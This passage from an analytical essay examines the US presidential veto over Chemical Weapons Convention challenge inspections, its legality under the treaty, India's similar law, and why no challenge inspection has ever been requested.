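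Smithson gave two reasons why governments would copy the clause. Some would have nothing to hide but would refuse to accept stricter inspections than the United States did. Others would use it to conceal chemical weapons. Without the American example, governments in the first group might have followed the rules. Those in the second have reason to turn inspectors away whatever American law says, but section 307 gives them a better excuse, which may make other countries slower to punish them.

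Kyl had reasoned in much the same way about another safeguard, the American warrant rules. He predicted that Iran, China or Russia would point to them and "similarly modify their interpretation of the CWC to suit their own objectives". He offered this as a reason to stay out of the treaty, but it applies at least as well to the veto. Section 307 is easier to copy than the warrant rules, because a foreign government needs only a leader who says that an inspection may threaten national security, and doesn't have to imitate or fake a judge and evidence.

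Domenici made this point with a recent example. Saddam Hussein had kept UN weapons inspectors out of his presidential palaces in Iraq, and Domenici suggested that Saddam's reasons were presumably similar to those in the American clause. Domenici was not opposed to secrecy, and his state was home to the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia. He had praised the bill in 1997 without mentioning the veto, but by 1998 he thought that the clause and two other restrictions in the bill would "protect those who want to cheat on this treaty".

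Both men nevertheless supported passing the implementing law. Biden said in 1998 that the administration had assured senators it was more important to enact the law than to spend more time on its faults. Domenici wanted to end the United States' violation of the treaty, which it was breaking by not having such a law. Their support for the bill is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the veto.

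#### Weaker complaints about other countries

The critics thought challenge inspections benefited the United States mainly by checking other countries. American troops serve in many parts of the world, and Biden argued that they would be safer if other countries had no chemical weapons. Section 307 protects sites in the United States, but the critics feared it would leave Americans elsewhere less safe, because other governments would refuse American requests for inspections on the same grounds.

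Tucker noted in 2001 that American intelligence officials had told Congress that Iran held several thousand metric tons of chemical agents, in weapons and in bulk. Yet the United States had never requested a challenge inspection there. He suggested that the United States might not want to reveal its intelligence, or might fear that Iran would demand an inspection of an American site in return. He argued that if Iran refused a request on national security grounds, the United States could not easily criticize it.

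Tucker had seen something similar when the United States was three years late in declaring its chemical industry to the OPCW. Iran, which was also late, used the American delay to excuse its own. This supports his general claim that American breaches make American complaints less effective. It is weaker evidence about the veto, because the late declaration was an actual breach that delayed inspections of American companies, while the veto was an unused power in a statute.

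Challenge inspections are meant for unclear cases. If Iran refused one in such a case, a fellow member that wanted to avoid a confrontation would find the American clause a convenient reason to do nothing. If the evidence against Iran were clear, the other members might judge the refusal by that evidence, whatever American law said.

#### What the Pentagon and the spy agencies had accepted

Smithson's 1998 essay also argued that the people with the most secrets to lose, in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, had agreed to the treaty's inspection rules, as had the chemical industry. They had all concluded that the treaty protected sensitive information well enough. In her view, the members of Congress who still objected were acting on false concerns. In *Still Rudderless* (1999), she added that the chemical industry had not asked Congress for the exemptions.

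This support is strong evidence that managed access would be enough in most cases, because the agencies would have had to host the inspectors themselves and had experience of doing so under other arms control treaties since the 1980s. But officials who work for the President seldom oppose a treaty that the President supports, so their public approval may have hidden some doubts. A department can also accept the average risk of inspections while still wanting a way out of the worst case, and the better defenses of the veto rest only on that need. The chemical industry's support is weak evidence about aerospace companies, whose association opposed the treaty.

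### Tucker's proposed pledge

Smithson wanted Congress to delete the clause. Tucker also favored repeal, but he doubted that conservatives in Congress would agree to remove all three of the American exemptions: the veto, the ban on sending samples abroad and the narrower rules on which plants must report. He therefore suggested that the new President, George W. Bush, pledge not to use the veto during his time in office, which Bush could do alone.

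Tucker linked the pledge to a proposal that the United States or a close ally launch a challenge inspection within a year against a country it suspected of a serious violation. He said the United States should also prepare to be inspected in retaliation. With the pledge in place, he wrote, Washington could request an inspection without the risk that the other country would claim the same "right" to refuse.

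That overstates what a pledge could do. The suspected country could still refuse, and it could point out that section 307 remained in force and that the next President might use it. But a pledge would take away its best excuse, since the United States would be accepting the same inspections it demanded of others. If the President made the promise formally to the other parties, it might have some legal force. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

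An administration that believed the veto would never be used would lose nothing by making the pledge, but anyone who takes the secret aircraft seriously would object that it gives up the protection in exactly the case for which the clause exists. A narrower promise might have satisfied more people. The President could have promised to refuse an inspection only after trying managed access, and to offer the OPCW another way to settle the suspicion. Nothing in section 307 prevents a President from doing so.

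### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute depends on whether a refusal under section 307 would break the treaty. Biden, Smithson and Leklem thought it would. Defenders of the veto must argue either that the treaty's national security language permits a refusal or that the President's constitutional duty justifies a breach.

The two sides also disagree about what other governments would do. Biden and Domenici made their predictions before the clause became law, and Tucker wrote less than three years after it did. Their case is much stronger if other countries later wrote similar vetoes into their own laws or cited the American one to keep inspectors out. If no country did either, the administration's claim that the clause was harmless looks better than it did at the time.

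The remaining question is whether a government can protect its secrets without a veto. Smithson relied on the agencies' judgment that managed access was enough, while the case for the veto depends on some sites being too sensitive for any inspection.

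## Whether the veto breaks the treaty

Congress probably did not break the Chemical Weapons Convention by passing section 307, but a President who used it to turn inspectors away almost certainly would. Most of the relevant law is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. But American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

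### Whether section 307 is a reservation

If section 307 were a reservation, it would be invalid under Article XXII, which bars reservations to the duty to admit challenge inspections. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a reservation as a unilateral statement that a state makes when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, in order to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. This definition applies whatever the statement is called, so Congress could not have avoided Article XXII just by calling section 307 an "exception".

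Section 307 came too late to meet this definition. A state also has to put a reservation in writing and send it to the other parties, but Congress addressed section 307 to the President.

When the United States ratified, it sent the other parties one condition, which was that it would not let samples leave for laboratories abroad. It specified that the condition "relates to the Annex on Implementation and Verification", probably because Article XXII is less strict about the Annexes than about the Articles. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, the official list of parties and their statements, records this condition but no American statement about refusing inspections.

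No state formally objected to the sample condition either. In the Convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank's *Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*, the objections column reads "no" for all 24 states listed. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that stays silent for 12 months is generally treated as having accepted another's reservation. That rule may help the United States defend the sample condition, but it does not help with section 307, because the United States never sent the other parties a reservation on refusals.

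Other governments had stated their own security concerns before section 307 became law. China declared in April 1997 that nobody should abuse challenge inspections or compromise security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. Pakistan declared that October that it would "never allow its sovereignty and national security to be compromised". Iran said in November that carrying out the treaty should not harm any party's national security. It also claimed a right to withdraw if its confidential information leaked in breach of the treaty.

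None of the three claimed a right to refuse an inspection. Pakistan's wording comes closest, although in context it is a warning against abuse. Each government could quote its statement if it ever turned inspectors away, but the statement would be no better a legal defense than section 307 is for the United States.

### Having the power and using it

Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, argued in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that the United States has promised to permit inspections, but has not promised to keep a power to refuse them out of its laws. On this view, the United States complies with the treaty until a President actually refuses an inspection.

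The main argument against this view comes from Article VII, which requires each party to "adopt the necessary measures to implement its obligations". Faiza Patel King, an OPCW official, noted in *Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that this duty could require a government to set up a regulatory system and enforce its laws, as well as pass them. A critic could say that a law allowing the President to cancel any inspection does not fully implement the duty to accept inspections.

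Trade law offers some support for the critic. In 1999 a World Trade Organization panel examined an American statute that let officials judge other countries' trade practices before the organization's procedures had finished. The panel found that reserving this discretion was inconsistent, on its face, with American obligations, because the threat alone could affect how other countries behaved. It did not find a breach, because the US government had promised to use the discretion only in ways the rules allowed. Challenge inspections also depend on deterrence, so a power to refuse them could do some harm before anyone uses it.

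Asada's view is still the better one. The trade panel relied on a specific rule against unilateral judgments and on the need to give private traders security, and the Convention has no close equivalent. Section 307 also leaves the President free to allow every inspection, and the rest of the Act gives officials the means to carry them out.

Practice under Article VII supports the same conclusion. According to King, only 53 states, about a third of the parties, had laws rated comprehensive enough in an OPCW survey. Washington has criticized governments for lacking such laws, but it has not called their failures breaches, as Koplow pointed out in *Train Wreck* (2013), a study of American violations of the Convention. It would be odd to treat an unused power in an otherwise detailed statute more severely than the lack of adequate laws.

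If a President refuses an inspection, the United States cannot use section 307 as a defense under international law. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The principle is much older than the Vienna Convention. Asada cites a 1932 opinion in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's world court, applied it even to a state's constitution, so an ordinary statute like section 307 has less claim to an exemption.

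### Possible defenses of a refusal

#### The objective of eliminating chemical weapons

The administration could argue that a refusal under section 307 respects the treaty's purpose, because the section requires any refusal to be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". But the parties promised to do particular things, and supporting the general aim does not allow a state to skip one of them.

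Koplow rejected a similar argument about the American stockpile. The United States missed the final deadline of April 29, 2012 for destroying its chemical weapons, and a defender could say that the treaty's real purpose was to destroy them eventually. Koplow replied that the negotiators had set precise deadlines and limited how far anyone could extend them. The negotiators were similarly precise about inspections, specifying the hour by which the host must give access.

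#### Constitutional limits

The treaty's clause on constitutional limits covers only obligations concerning property rights and searches. It can protect a factory owner from an unlawful search, but it does not cover the President's duty as commander in chief to guard military secrets. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), an anonymous commentary in a Federalist Society newsletter, read the clause too broadly when it described it as recognizing "the primacy of domestic constitutional obligations" in general.

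Even a valid constitutional objection would not keep the inspectors out of the country. Asada argued that a government that could not get a warrant would still have to admit the team and negotiate whatever access its constitution allowed. The U.S. Senate's Condition 12, on the Constitution's priority over the treaty, does not change this, because the United States left it out of the statement it deposited with the UN.

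#### Sensitive sites

Article IX places the host's right to protect sensitive installations directly after its duty to provide access, so the host has to respect both. The Federalist Society commentary claimed that Western governments had won a right, in limited circumstances, to use documents to prove a facility's compliance without admitting inspectors. That may be true of a particular building, but not of a whole site.

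When the negotiators wanted to excuse a failure to give access, they wrote the excuse into the treaty. For example, a party may have a military base in a country that has not joined the treaty, and that country may refuse to let inspectors in. The party must take all necessary measures to get them in and, if it fails, show that it took those measures. Asada concluded that the party would then not be in breach. The treaty has no similar excuse for a government that keeps inspectors out of its own territory for security reasons.

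Asada also considered Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. Both countries are parties to the treaty, but Cuba does not recognize the American lease, and it declared on joining that inspectors going to the base should enter through a place Cuba chooses. Asada argued that the United States would still have to accept a challenge inspection there, even if Cuba requested it. A base's military importance and a requesting state's hostility may justify strict managed access, but they do not remove the duty to accept the inspection.

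#### Necessity

International law sometimes excuses a state that breaks an obligation in order to protect itself from disaster. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state can plead necessity only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states. The plea also fails if the obligation rules it out or if the state helped to create the danger.

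Section 307 requires only a possible threat, which is far easier to show than necessity. To plead necessity, the administration would have to show that shrouds, restricted routes and limits on who enters could not protect the secret. It would also have to explain why it had agreed to inspections of such sites. The plea might succeed in an extraordinary case, such as a weapon that even a brief visit would expose and that nobody could move or cover in five days, but it would excuse the refusal only while the danger lasted.

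The International Court of Justice set a high standard for such excuses in 1997, when it ruled on Hungary's withdrawal from a joint dam project with Slovakia. It rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the environmental dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. Koplow emphasized another part of the ruling, on whether performance had become impossible, where the court noted that the dam treaty had its own procedure for adjusting the project. The Convention likewise has a procedure for protecting secrets, which makes it harder to argue that a host had to go outside the treaty.

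Some treaties let a government judge its own security needs. The main world trade agreement allows a member to take certain actions that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A similar clause in the Convention would have given the President a much better defense.

### What American courts would do

An American court would probably uphold the refusal if it agreed to hear a case. The Constitution makes both treaties and acts of Congress federal law, without ranking one above the other. When they conflict, courts apply the later one. The Supreme Court used this later-in-time rule in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) to reject sugar importers' claim that a treaty with the Dominican Republic exempted them from a duty that Congress had imposed afterward. Section 307 is later than the Convention, so courts would apply it if the two directly conflicted.

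A court might not need the rule. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court wrote that the Convention is not self-executing, which means it creates no law for American courts to enforce until Congress passes legislation. Congress did that in the Implementation Act, which includes the veto. A challenger could not easily use the treaty's duty to admit inspectors against a statute that allows the President to refuse them.

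The challenger's best hope would be a rule of interpretation from 1804, under which courts avoid reading a statute to violate international law if another reading is possible. In 1988 a federal judge in New York applied it to keep the Palestine Liberation Organization's UN mission open. Congress had banned the organization's offices in the United States, but the judge found that it had not clearly intended to override the agreement under which the UN has its headquarters there.

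Section 307 is much harder to read that way. Congress put the section in the law that implements the Convention, so it plainly had treaty inspections in mind. If a court allowed only the refusals that the treaty permits, the section would have almost no effect.

Even if an American court upheld a president's refusal of an inspection, the refusal could still breach the treaty. In *Breard v. Greene* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to stop the execution of a Paraguayan whom officials had not told of his right to contact his consulate. It ruled this way partly because a 1996 statute took priority over the earlier treaty on consular rights. Three years later, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the same treaty in its treatment of two German brothers whom Arizona had executed.

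### A refusal at a defense contractor's plant

Suppose a state party accuses an aerospace company in California of making nerve agent and requests a challenge inspection of a plant where the company builds parts for a secret aircraft. The Executive Council does not block the request, and the Director-General notifies Washington. The company is willing to admit the inspectors under managed access, but the President invokes section 307.

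The United States breaks the treaty when it turns the inspectors away at the airport. If it lets them reach the plant but keeps them outside, it breaks the treaty by the 108-hour deadline for access at the latest. Until then, the President can reverse the decision. The United States would have a better defense under the constitutional clause if the company had refused entry and a judge had denied a warrant.

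The OPCW cannot force its way in. The Director-General would report the refusal to the Executive Council, which could ask the United States to admit the team by a certain date. That request would normally need 28 of the 41 votes. The United States would probably have a seat on the Council and could vote on the request, though not on whether to block the inspection. The Council would not have to decide whether the plant made nerve agent, because the refusal itself would be public and hard to dispute.

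If the United States ignored the deadline, the Council could recommend that the Conference of the States Parties restrict or suspend American rights under the treaty. The Conference tries to decide by consensus, but it can act by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. In April 2021, after Syria missed a deadline that the Council had set in response to chemical attacks, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to take away Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Council. A majority that large is unlikely to vote against the United States over a single refused inspection without evidence of a weapons program.

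In an especially grave case, the Council or the Conference could refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States is a permanent member and could veto them. The General Assembly can only recommend measures.

Going to court would also be difficult, because under the Convention parties can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The OPCW could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorized the request, which the United States could not veto. The opinion would not be binding, but it would make the American legal position much harder to defend.

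The other parties could also treat the refusal as a material breach, which the Vienna Convention defines as the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. According to a legal commentary Koplow cites, obstructing inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention could be an example. He points out that the definition does not require bad faith, so a refusal could be a material breach even if the President sincerely feared exposing a military secret.

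Koplow's example suggests that the formal response to a veto might be mild. He considered the United States' failure to destroy its chemical weapons by the deadline a material breach, but no OPCW body called it one, and Iran was the only party that openly did. American diplomats had limited the damage by being open about the delay and promising to finish the work. A President who refused an inspection would have a harder time getting other parties to be as patient, because the refusal would be secretive.

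The requesting state could respond on its own, because a party specially affected by a material breach may suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and the offender. It could announce that it would no longer accept challenge inspections requested by the United States. It could not plausibly claim a right to make chemical weapons, because the treaty bans making them "under any circumstances".

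## Whether other countries copied the veto and whether it weakened inspections

India wrote a very similar power into its own law less than two years after Congress passed section 307. No other country is known to have copied the clause, and no government is publicly known to have cited the American veto to keep inspectors out. Challenge inspections have failed in practice because no state party has ever requested one, but most of the likely reasons have little to do with section 307.

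### What other governments said

Iran is the only government known to have publicly criticized the American law. At the OPCW's first review conference, in April 2003, the American delegation accused Iran of stockpiling blister, blood and choking agents and of making some nerve agent. Iran used its right of reply the same day to call the United States "the only State party which has enacted national legislation clearly contrary to the Convention" and to warn that others "might follow suit" (Iran 2003).

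The delegation did not name a section of the law, so it may have meant the veto, the ban on sending samples abroad, or both. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister listed seven dangers to the treaty in *Statement* (Khoshro, 2003). One was that some countries used "reservations" to make the treaty's requirements subject to domestic law. He did not name the United States, but his wording fits the sample ban better than the veto, because the US had formally notified the other parties of the ban when it ratified the treaty.

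Iran was also wrong to call the United States the only such country, since India's Parliament had passed its own veto almost three years earlier. The Iranian delegates either did not know about the Indian law or preferred to criticize the government that had just accused them. Because Iran was defending itself, its complaint is weak evidence of how much the veto worried governments in general.

In later years Iran concentrated on other grievances. Iran (2021) criticized the United States for missing the 2012 deadline to destroy its chemical weapons, and did not mention the implementing law. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. The complaints in Iran (2025) included American research on chemical "non-lethal agents" and sanctions that hinder trade in chemicals.

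No public statement about section 307 by a European, Russian, Chinese or Indian official has come to light. Diplomats may have raised it in the OPCW's Executive Council, which does not meet in public. According to Smithson, José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who then headed the OPCW, told the *New York Times* in 1998 that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the treaty's implementation. He was speaking for the inspectors, not for any government.

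### What American experts reported

American experts described a stronger reaction than the public record shows, but some of what they wrote was prediction. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998), a news report from the month the law passed, noted a concern that other states could copy the restrictions. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, called the exemptions a dangerous precedent and urged Congress to repeal them.

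Tucker wrote in 2001 that several governments had taken note of the American exemptions and that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate them". In 2004 Smithson wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Russia, China, India and even American allies had threatened to copy the exemptions unless the United States changed them.

These reports are hard to check because neither author named an official, a document or a bill. Both also discussed the veto together with other exemptions, so a government that threatened to copy "the exemptions" may have meant only the sample ban. The most specific threat on record was about samples. Smithson's 1999 essay cited a newspaper report that two countries had told Bustani they would adopt the same ban.

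Smithson's later article was also out of date about India, which by then had passed a law, not just made threats. But she added that, apart from the threats, the exemptions had caused "remarkably little fuss" abroad. That fits the public record and is evidence against the idea that the veto caused an international outcry.

### India's section 4

The clearest case of imitation is section 4 of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*. The Act dates from August 26, 2000, and section 4 came into force on July 1, 2005. Section 4 resembles section 307 in its basic design but differs in the details.

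| | United States, section 307 | India, section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The President | The Central Government |
| Which sites | Any facility in the United States | Chemical weapons production facilities in India |
| Test | The inspection may pose a threat | The government considers the inspection to be against India's interest |
| Grounds | National security | National security or economic interests |
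| Stated limit | Refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons | None |

India's choice of sites is narrow and rather odd. The Act does not define a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility", but it gives undefined terms their meaning in the Convention, where the phrase roughly covers equipment and buildings designed or used after 1945 to make chemical weapons or fill munitions with them. Read literally, section 4 would let India keep inspectors out of the plants that the treaty exists to inspect, but not out of a hangar with a secret aircraft in it. The need to protect secrets of that kind is the best argument for the American veto.

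A government that relied on the literal meaning of section 4 to refuse an inspection would also come close to admitting that the suspected site was a chemical weapons plant, because it would have to treat the site as one. Indian lawyers could avoid this by arguing that the section covers any site that another country alleges to be such a plant. Most challenge inspections would then fall under the section, and India's power to refuse them would be nearly as broad as the American one.

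India's grounds for refusal are broader than those in the United States. The Indian government could openly refuse an inspection just to protect a commercial formula, or perhaps even to avoid the cost of interrupting production. It also doesn't need to find a threat, only a conflict with India's interests. The Indian test is stricter in one respect, because the government has to consider the inspection to be against those interests, while an American President needs only to find that it may be a threat.

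Section 3 of the Indian Act gives the treaty provisions listed in the Act's Schedule the force of law in India, whatever "any other law" may provide. If the Schedule lists the duty to admit inspectors, a challenger could argue that this duty overrides section 4. But section 4 is in the same Act, so section 3 would probably not override it.

#### Whether India followed the American model

The timing and wording of the Indian Act both suggest that its drafters knew section 307. They were writing less than two years after Congress passed it. The Act lets the Indian government "deny the request for such inspection", much as section 307 lets the President "deny a request to inspect". Tucker's report that India was copying the exemptions appeared eight months after the Indian Act.

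However, no public document shows that the drafters worked from the American text, and India had its own reasons to want such a power. In May 2000 the OPCW's magazine published India's view of challenge inspections, which Asada quotes. India compared them to entering another person's house and argued that this should never become a "casual, routine, repetitive activity". It also warned that states might abuse the right to request them. The American clause probably made section 4 easier to defend, but India might well have passed something similar without it.

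The copy of the Act on the website of India's National Authority, the country's official contact with the OPCW, shows no amendment to section 4. There is also no public case of India using the power.

### Russia and other national laws

Tucker did not identify the steps he believed Russia had taken, and no Russian equivalent of section 307 is publicly known. There is better evidence that Russia copied the way American officials treated inspectors. Smithson reported that American hosts limited how many munitions inspectors could tag for sampling and refused to let them weigh large containers of chemical agent. Russia and South Korea then repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for restricting tagging, sampling and analysis. India objected to weighing equipment after its officials on the Executive Council had seen an American agreement with similar limits.

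This imitation began independently of section 307. Inspectors first visited American sites in mid-1997, more than a year before the veto became law, and other governments could see how the United States treated them. The imitation also had limits. Smithson particularly credited Russia with helping inspectors repair equipment and volunteering documents that supported its declarations.

Most of the other national laws that experts have compared deal with uncooperative owners. According to Asada, Britain, France, Canada and Australia provide for warrants when a site owner refuses a challenge inspection, while Japan imposes a fine. Germany's 1994 law requires owners to tolerate inspections. None of these six countries appears to have given its government an express power to refuse inspections.

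Asada's silence about other countries does not prove that they have no veto, because he did not mention India's section 4 either. A government may also be able to block an inspection through more ordinary powers. In Britain, for instance, a minister authorizes inspections, and refusing to do so could have much the same effect as a veto.

King cited an OPCW survey in which only 96 states, or 58 percent of the parties, had an implementing law. A government that wants to turn inspectors away at the airport can often do so without a statute, although a statute makes the refusal easier to justify at home. The absence of a similar veto in other countries' laws is therefore only modest evidence that they would let inspectors in.

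### The late American declarations

European governments resisted inspections in 1999 because the United States had not yet declared its chemical industry, not because of the veto. The treaty required each party to declare its relevant chemical plants within 30 days of joining, but the United States did so in May 2000, three years late. Congress had been slow to pass the implementing law, and government departments then quarreled over which would lead the work.

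Until the US declaration arrived, the OPCW could not carry out routine inspections of American chemical companies, so industry inspections had to be done at other countries' companies. According to Levy, European governments protested that their countries had received close to 60 percent of all industry inspections in 1998. Smithson reported that Italy, China, France and Germany were among the states that threatened in the Executive Council to stop inspections on their territory until the United States complied. Tucker wrote that the European states did refuse additional inspections in 1999.

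The inspectors lost a good deal of work as a result. Levy reported that they could have done two or three industry missions a week in the second half of 1999, but that Bustani expected only "a token rate". The dispute also complicated the OPCW's 2000 budget, because members insisted that inspectors visit American plants before they returned to plants elsewhere.

Section 307 did not cause any of this. The veto and the rules for collecting industry data were in the same bill, and the bill's slow passage delayed the declaration. But the longest delay came from the fight over sanctions connected with Iran's missile program. If the Senate had deleted the veto in 1997, the declaration would probably have been just as late.

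The late declaration immediately burdened European companies, and their governments retaliated within two years. Section 307 did those governments no harm as long as no President used it, which may be why there is so little public record of them objecting to it.

Routine inspections recovered after the American declaration. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) reported a total of 3,000 inspections in 80 countries, and by October 2017 the OPCW had carried out about 6,600. If the veto had made governments generally less willing to admit inspectors, those two decades of inspections should have shown some sign of it.

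Governments did weaken routine inspections in other ways. According to Smithson, Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule that lets host officials photocopy the inspectors' notebooks. The Executive Council upheld it in January 1998, although the OPCW's lawyers had advised that the notebooks were inviolable. Smithson feared that inspectors would stop writing down their suspicions. Tucker reported that American officials defined the boundaries of plants so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. The notebook rule came before section 307 became law, and American officials did not need the section to draw the boundaries narrowly.

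### Challenge inspections that nobody requested

The record of challenge inspections is much worse. In 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year in the treaty's early years, according to Robert Mathews, an Australian scientist who helped draft it. No country had requested one by 2020, when Jonathan Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, urged the United States to make the first request. There is no public sign of a request between then and late 2026.

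The critics' main prediction was that governments would cite section 307 when they refused challenge inspections. That prediction is untested because no one has requested a challenge inspection. Any harm from the veto must therefore have been less direct, such as discouraging requests or helping governments that wanted to restrict them.

#### The claim that consultations must come first

Tucker reported in 2001 that China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia had argued that a state may request a challenge inspection only after exhausting all consultations. Article IX provides only that parties "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clear up doubts among themselves, "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection.

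The European Union interprets this to mean that consultation is optional. Greengarden explained in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) that the drafting history supports this reading. An earlier draft required states to make every effort to consult, but the negotiators replaced "shall" with the weaker "should, whenever possible". Asada agreed that the EU's reading is legally correct, although he saw some merit in the other side's concerns.

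A rule requiring consultations before an inspection would weaken inspections more than the American veto. A suspected government could prolong the talks for months while it cleaned up a site, without having to refuse the inspection or claim a threat to its security. The rule would also apply to every request in every country.

Resistance to challenge inspections predates section 307 and led to the demand for consultations. During the negotiations in 1989, Britain proposed adding "ad hoc" inspections that would not involve an accusation. Developing countries opposed them, partly because they looked too much like challenge inspections.

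The preference for consultation has lasted. In 2021, Iran argued that the United States should use the treaty's procedures instead of making public accusations. Iran said it had cleared up some American questions through them, but that the United States had not answered a question from Iran.

#### The risk of finding nothing

The best-documented reason for American reluctance is the fear that inspectors would find nothing. Donald Mahley, a senior State Department official, told the Arms Control Association in 2008 that Washington worried about the political repercussions of such a result. Asada had also argued that chemical weapons are hard to find and that the public might take an inconclusive inspection as proof of innocence. The United States would then find it harder to justify acting alone against the suspect.

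The OPCW inspected Syria's Barzah research center, near Damascus, twice in 2017 and reported no activity that broke the treaty. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three Syrian sites, firing 76 missiles at Barzah alone. Greengarden used the inspection results to question the choice of target. Critics could make the same argument against a government that requested a challenge inspection if inspectors found nothing.

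Because challenge inspections have gone unused for so long, requesting one has also become politically harder. A South African delegate said the message of such an inspection is "I am pretty sure you are cheating." European governments avoided this problem under a separate agreement on military transparency. It originally required them to have doubts about another state's compliance and to give reasons for an inspection, but they requested inspections so routinely, with 21 carried out in 1994 alone, that they dropped both requirements. The first government to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would have no such routine to rely on.

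#### Protecting intelligence sources

A government may also decide not to request an inspection because it wants to protect its spies and satellites. Even if it leaves the intelligence out of its request, its choice of building can reveal what it knows. Asada, like Tucker, thought this might help explain why the United States never asked for an inspection in Iran.

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. Greengarden pointed out that people in Syria had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks online, so a government could have built its case without secret sources. Researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the Syrian government. The United States and its allies had far more public evidence than they ever had about Iran, but they still did not request an inspection.

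#### Retaliation and the veto

Section 307 matters most if an accused country retaliates by asking to inspect an American site. Asada thought the veto could put Washington in an uneasy position in that case. Tucker had also suggested the possibility of retaliation as a reason for American restraint.

The veto probably does not make American officials more afraid of retaliation. Without section 307, the United States would have to admit the inspectors, so an administration that feared a retaliatory inspection would have just as much reason not to provoke one. The veto gives the President the option to refuse, and it would discourage American requests only if it also created pressure to use that option, for example from members of Congress who asked why the President was not using a power they had provided. This is plausible, but no official has publicly given it as a reason for not requesting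 inspections.

Greengarden thought the United States could reduce the risk by making its request jointly with allies. He also expected the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request that had no evidence behind it. He was probably too confident about the Council, because it needs a large majority to stop an inspection. He did not mention section 307 when he discussed what might deter Washington.

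The American veto is an even weaker explanation for why other countries have never requested a challenge inspection. Britain argued in 2000 that these inspections would deter cheating better if states used them regularly, but it has never requested one. It appears to have no equivalent of section 307, so it could accept a retaliatory inspection without a domestic fight over a veto. British officials may have feared that the target would cite the American law and refuse, but the risk of finding nothing and the damage to relations with the accused country are simpler explanations.

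#### Other ways to investigate

Governments have also found ways to investigate without a challenge inspection. In Syria, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, and in 2016 the Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections of Barzah. Syria needed no American precedent to postpone the first visit to Barzah. It cited security concerns, and the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the government first received notice. They did not see every part of the site.

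Other countries have asked for technical assistance visits, in which OPCW experts collect samples at a government's invitation. Britain requested one in 2018, after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. Germany did the same in 2020, while doctors in Berlin were treating the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve agent in both cases. In October 2021 a group of 45 countries put formal questions to Russia about the Navalny poisoning under Article IX, but they did not ask to inspect a Russian site.

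A technical assistance visit takes place in the country that asks for it, so the accused government cannot refuse it and its domestic law makes no difference. But inspectors on such a visit cannot enter the accused country's laboratories. Only a challenge inspection could have let them into Russia's laboratories without its invitation.

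## Whether secrets can be protected without a veto

No government has hosted a challenge inspection, so the evidence on whether managed access protects secrets comes from rehearsals. British and American officials held dozens from the late 1980s on. The results suggest a well-prepared host can protect most secrets without turning inspectors away. Chemical sampling was the weak point, because it can reveal what a plant makes even if the inspectors never go inside.

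Some governments have wanted more protection than managed access gives and have persuaded other countries to write it into an agreement. The United States did this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear sites. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests also lets a host restrict inspectors' access to some areas.

### The British trials

Britain was the first country to rehearse challenge inspections. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, said in June 1989 that trials at military sites would help negotiators write effective rules, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament. By November 1990 the Ministry of Defence had finished six practice inspections at government sites. Archie Hamilton, a defense minister, did not name the sites, but he said the ministry wanted to know whether it could show that Britain was obeying a chemical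 weapons ban while protecting its secrets, "particularly at sensitive sites" (Hansard 1990).

Britain shared its results with the other negotiators in a 25-page paper, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). Britain also reported on two joint trials with Germany and on others at civil chemical plants in 1991, according to the list of papers in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

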